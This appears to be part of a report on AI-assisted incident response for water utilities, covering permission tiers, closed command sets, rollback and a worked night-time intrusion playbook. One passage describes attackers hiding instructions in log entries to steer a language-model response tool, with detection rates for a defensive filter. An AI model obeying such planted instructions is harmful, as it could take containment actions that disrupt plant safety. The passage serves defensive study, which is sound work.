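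For familiar events, a playbook may work better without a language model. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a response system for a school network in which fixed rules choose the playbook and a small language model only adds advice. In 30 runs on ten invented cases, the rules and stored instructions alone passed every automatic check. With the model added, 18 runs passed, and analysis took about 38 seconds longer. The cases suited fixed rules because all the alert types were known in advance, and a larger model might have done better.

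Playbooks go out of date when the plant changes. For example, an entry may rely on a float switch to run a pump after a contractor has removed the switch. Each entry therefore needs an owner, and it needs retesting after any change to the equipment it covers. Niedermaier also recommends writing and testing the firewall rules beforehand, so that nobody has to work out the syntax during an attack.

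Playbook entries that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when the same trigger closed both of Golden Valley's working towers. The playbook therefore needs system-wide limits, such as never cutting off two tanks at once. Two of Ghanem's fixed rules serve a similar purpose. One forbids changes to network zones during an emergency unless someone approved them in advance. The other forbids restricting commands to equipment during a safety-critical recovery, when operators may urgently need to send them.

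### From advice to limited automation

Ghanem recommends introducing a tool in five stages:

1. List the equipment, accounts, remote connections, normal traffic and safety limits.
2. Pick actions that are low-risk, measurable and reversible.
3. Train and test the tool in a simulator that includes routine maintenance, false alarms and late data.
4. Run it on the site in advisory mode, and record which recommendations operators accept or reject.
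5. Automate only the lowest-risk actions, such as extra logging for a limited time or decoys in isolated parts of the network.

High-impact actions still need approval unless the site has authorised them for a specific emergency. Suspending a vendor's account goes further than the actions Ghanem would automate first, so the entry above would need that authorisation.

The stages are sensible but untested, since ADS-OT's results come from a simulated factory. Their main weakness is that a utility under pressure to save staff time may move from advice to automation before it has learned much. It would help to decide in advance what standard the tool must meet to advance, and to require its return to advisory mode after a harmful recommendation or a major software update.

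### Tiers of permission

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) divides a tool's actions into three tiers. The tool may gather information by itself. It may take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second program has checked the evidence. A person must approve disconnecting a computer or shutting down part of the network. The design includes a rollback script for every action, a trial run on a software copy of the network, and a switch that reduces the tool to rule-based monitoring in under a minute.

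They tested it on records from the office network of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a team of testers. It caught 87 per cent of the attacks, and 91 per cent of the events it flagged were attacks. Recommendations took a median of 6.3 seconds to reach the analyst's screen. The paper's summary describes this as a full cycle including human approval, but the listed timings stop at the recommendation.

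The learned policy chooses only which evidence to look up and when to give a verdict, so the scores measure how well it recognises attacks, not whether its containment is safe. The paper gives no test results for the rollback scripts, the trial runs or the switch. One passage requires a person's approval for every change to the infrastructure, but another allows reversible steps to run automatically, so a buyer would have to find out which the software does.

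A utility also can't copy the tiers directly, because they classify actions by their effect on the network. Quarantining a workstation is easy to reverse, but the workstation may be the only one from which operators can change the chlorine dose. The permission should depend on both the action and the device.

### Closed command sets

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits a language model to six commands: block an address, stop a program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script prepared in advance. The model picks a command and supplies only its target, such as an address. An ordinary program checks that the command is on the list and that the target has the right form, builds the full instruction from a template, and scans the result for anything forbidden.

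The researchers also put a filter in front of the model to catch instructions that an attacker had hidden in log entries. They tested it on 200 malicious texts and 1,000 harmless log lines. The model alone recognised 25 per cent of the malicious texts. Adding the filter raised this to 94.5 per cent and blocked one harmless line. Eleven malicious texts still got through, which is why the command list matters. The filter also raised the median time for a call from 0.3 to 14 seconds.

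In a live trial with three kinds of simulated attack, the tool produced 41 proposals from 54 alerts. All waited for approval, and nobody carried any out. For password guessing, all 36 proposals named the right command and the right address. One proposal to stop a malicious program named the wrong target, in a form that the checker would have rejected. When an intruder misused a valid account, the model proposed four times to block the intruder's address, when it should have proposed disabling the user.

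Koutidis and colleagues count that last error as contained because blocking an address is an approved command. This gives a utility little protection. The intruder could return from another address, and the list of approved commands doesn't stop a valid command from being applied to the wrong device, such as a chlorine PLC, whose address has the same form as any other.

A water utility's list should therefore specify the targets as well as the commands. "End the session of one of these four vendor accounts" is much safer than "block an address". Huynh and colleagues keep a list of protected addresses and check it when the alert arrives and again just before acting, in case someone has added an address in between. Koutidis and colleagues haven't tested their system on industrial equipment.

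### Restoring the network and restoring the water

Rollback means returning the network and the process to a known good state after a containment action. Restoring the network can be quick. In the demonstration by Powell and colleagues, an operator could reset the firewall from a screen, but reloading and checking the PLC's program needed an outage of about four hours. The laptop with the engineering software had gone to the investigators as evidence, so engineers first had to set up another and transfer the licence. A utility with only one such laptop could be unable to reload the program.

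Restoring the water takes longer than restoring the setting, and some of it can't be restored at all. If the example plant underdoses a flow of 400 m³/h for half an hour, 200 m³ of poorly treated water enters storage or the pipes. Restoring the setting fixes only the water that follows, so staff may have to add chlorine, flush mains, take samples and warn customers.

A drained tank also has to refill. Suppose the example hill tank has fallen to its reserve of 250 m³. With the pumps delivering 250 m³/h and customers drawing 150 m³/h, it takes three and a half hours to regain the lost 350 m³. If the network returns to normal during a morning peak of 300 m³/h, the water level keeps falling until demand drops below what the pumps deliver.

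A restarted plant may need to run its filters to waste until the water is clear, and refill its mains slowly. Laboratory tests add time, as in Golden Valley, where the boil-water notice stayed in force for more than a day after pressure returned. Under the playbook, an incident should therefore stay open until chlorine, pressure and tank levels have been normal for an agreed time.

Reconnecting too early may let the attacker back in. Staff first have to close the route the attacker used, usually by resetting passwords and requiring a second proof of identity, and look for other routes. They also need a backup they can trust. Powell and colleagues kept theirs on storage that prevents changes, and compared checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has been altered. Even a clean backup saved in August may contain a chlorine target or pump schedule that doesn't suit January.

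### Blocks that expire

A time limit stops a mistaken block from lasting all night. But if the attack is real and nobody is watching, the attacker can get back in when the block expires, as could have happened with the one-hour block in the Darktrace case.

Whether a block should end automatically at its deadline depends on which mistake would do more harm, lifting it too early or keeping it too long. A block on a vendor's account can stay until a person lifts it, because the plant can run for a day without that vendor. A block on a tank's level signal should end automatically well before the tank runs low, perhaps after 45 minutes if the tank would run low in 2 hours 20 minutes. In both cases, the tool should warn the operator before the deadline.

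If the attacker and the level signal use the same link, no time limit is safe and the signal needs another route. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, joint guidance from January 2026, suggests data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. With a diode, a site can cut its other connections and still send readings out.

The timer that ends a temporary block should run on the firewall, because if it runs inside the tool and the tool crashes, the block becomes permanent. A crash can also leave it unclear whether a command took effect. After a restart, the system built by Huynh and colleagues compares its records with the firewall. If the rule is there, it marks the job as done. If it can't tell, it puts the incident on hold for a person and doesn't repeat the command. This worked in both of their tests. At a water plant, the hold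 should also trigger a phone call, because the uncertain rule may be cutting off a pump.

### A vendor session at 2 a.m.

This invented playbook uses the example plant, which treats 100 m³ an hour at night with 1.5 mg/L of chlorine. The flow meter and chlorine analyser are wired directly to the dosing PLC. The on-call operator lives 20 minutes away and normally monitors the plant through the office link. A data diode also sends chlorine and tank readings to the operator's phone. The vendor's remote access should be open only during booked jobs, but someone left it open after a visit.

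| Time | Evidence | What the tool does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The vendor's account logs in with no job booked | Records the session and asks for a second proof of identity | Nothing yet |
| 2:03 | The session passes that check and connects to the dosing PLC | Ends the session, suspends the account and phones the operator | Answers at 2:08 and logs in |
| 2:18 | The chlorine target has dropped from 1.5 to 0.5 mg/L | Displays the old and new values | Restores the target and phones the vendor |
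| 2:28 | The vendor says nobody is working on the plant | Looks for other connections to the PLC | Alerts the manager and prepares to leave |
| 2:30 | An office computer tries to reach the same PLC | Asks to cut the office link | Approves the cut and drives to the plant |
| 2:50 | The PLC's program differs from the saved copy | Takes no further action | Tests the water, puts dosing on local control, then isolates the PLC |

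The tool may act alone at 2:03 because the action affects one account, which staff can easily restore. NCSC describes the same approach, in which a site revokes one supplier's access and keeps the others connected. If a program transfer had already begun, the tool would leave the session open and refer the decision to the operator.

The operator checks the chlorine reading, flow, tank level and dosing target before looking at the network. The operator then calls the vendor on the number in the contract, since an intruder may have supplied the one in a recent email. By 2:18, about 25 m³ of water has received a third of its normal chlorine dose. If it mixes fully with the 1,070 m³ in a clearwell like the one in EPA's example, the average chlorine level falls by less than 2 per cent.

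The playbook allows the office link to be cut only if there are signs of a second route into the plant and a test of running without the link has succeeded in the past six months. Because the cut removes the operator's usual remote view, the operator must also be about to leave for the plant, and the readings on the phone must be working.

The operator moves dosing to local control when the PLC itself can no longer be trusted. They first test the chlorine with a portable kit, because the screen could be showing false values. They then set the pump by hand to 1.2 litres an hour and check that it keeps running before they isolate the PLC. Someone has to stay to raise the setting to 4.8 litres an hour when the flow reaches 400 m³/h in the morning.

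Only the operator in charge or the duty manager may decide to stop the plant. They would stop it if tests confirmed that poorly disinfected water was leaving the plant and they couldn't restore the dose. If they stopped it at 3 a.m., with the hill tank holding 600 m³ and customers drawing 50 m³/h, the tank would lose 150 m³ by 6 a.m. A morning demand of 300 m³/h would then lower it to its reserve by 6:40, so they would have about 3 hours 40 minutes to repair the dosing or arrange another supply. A relay wired to the chlorine analyser also stops the outflow if the chlorine stays below 0.5 mg/L for 15 minutes, and it works without the PLC or the tool.

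Service returns in this order:

1. Staff reset the stolen password and remove the office computer from the network.
2. An engineer reloads the PLC from a trusted copy and checks its settings while the pump runs on local control.
3. The operator returns dosing to automatic and watches it through at least one large change in flow.
4. Staff reconnect the PLC to the operator screens, and later the office link, testing each connection.
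5. The vendor regains access last, for a booked job.

### If nobody answers

The tool phones a standby operator at 2:08 and the duty manager at 2:13. The Wisconsin Administrative Code calls for this kind of preparation, including standby operators for unattended periods, a manual that lists primary and secondary responders, and alarms for intrusion and for a chemical feed outside its range.

Meanwhile the vendor's account stays suspended. At 2:30 the tool may cut the office link by itself, but only if the utility has authorised this in advance, the last test succeeded and the tanks are at least half full. It must not isolate the PLC, change the dosing or stop the plant, however long it waits for a reply.

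This leaves the chlorine target at 0.5 mg/L. If the clearwell mixes fully, the water leaving it would still contain about 1.2 mg/L at 6 a.m., ignoring the chlorine that the water uses up. If some water took a shortcut through the tank, water with less chlorine would come out sooner. A plant with a tenth of the storage has much less time. If the intruder had switched off the chlorine pump there, the chlorine level would fall below 0.5 mg/L after about 1 hour 10 minutes, and the relay would stop the outflow 15 minutes later.

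Restoring the target would be the most useful step here, but no isolation does that. Changing a dose is also a safety decision, which the agencies advise against giving to AI such as language models. A fixed rule in the PLC that rejects any target below 1.0 mg/L would work better, unless the intruder had changed the program, in which case the relay would still provide protection.

### If the alert was false

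Suppose the vendor's technician was doing legitimate work. The day shift had asked for the chlorine analyser to be calibrated but forgot to book it, a failure to communicate like the one in the Mimlitz case, where nobody called him about his login from Russia. The operator learns this at 2:28, 25 minutes after the account was suspended.

The process may still need attention, because the technician may have temporarily lowered the target for the job and the analyser may be half calibrated. If the analyser reads too high, the PLC will cut the dose. The operator tests the water by hand, or asks someone nearby to do it, before trusting the reading. A supervisor then restores the account, and the technician finishes the job in a recorded session.

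Staff should record the cause and fix the booking process, but they shouldn't exempt the vendor from future alerts. The NCSC warns that sites sometimes switch off monitoring rules during maintenance, and that attackers can use this to hide. A booking doesn't prove that the activity is legitimate, since an intruder could have made it.

### Testing the playbook and the tool

The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an incident step by step. Powell and colleagues suggest using their scenarios for this. An exercise can reveal that two people each thought the other could approve a shutdown. Staff also have to disconnect real links during planned maintenance, because talking through an incident can't reveal that a valve has seized or that a screen needs the office server to log in. At least one drill should begin with a phone call at night, and in another the first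 person called shouldn't answer.

The tool can run alongside the plant without authority to act. It receives live data and records what it would have done, and operators judge each recommendation against what was happening at the time. With this method, Koutidis and colleagues caught the model's tendency to choose the wrong command before it could affect anything.

Such a trial has to be long. If operators judge 60 recommendations and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as 4.9 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 recommendations without a harmful one, or around seven months at ten alerts a week.

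Nearly all of those alerts would be false, so the trial reveals little about how the tool handles a real attack. Staff have to add simulated intrusions, preferably without telling the people on duty which alerts are staged. The trial also can't show what an action would have done to the water, because nobody carried it out. To find out, the utility has to perform the action under supervision, with full tanks and an operator at the pump, and record chlorine and tank levels until both return to normal.
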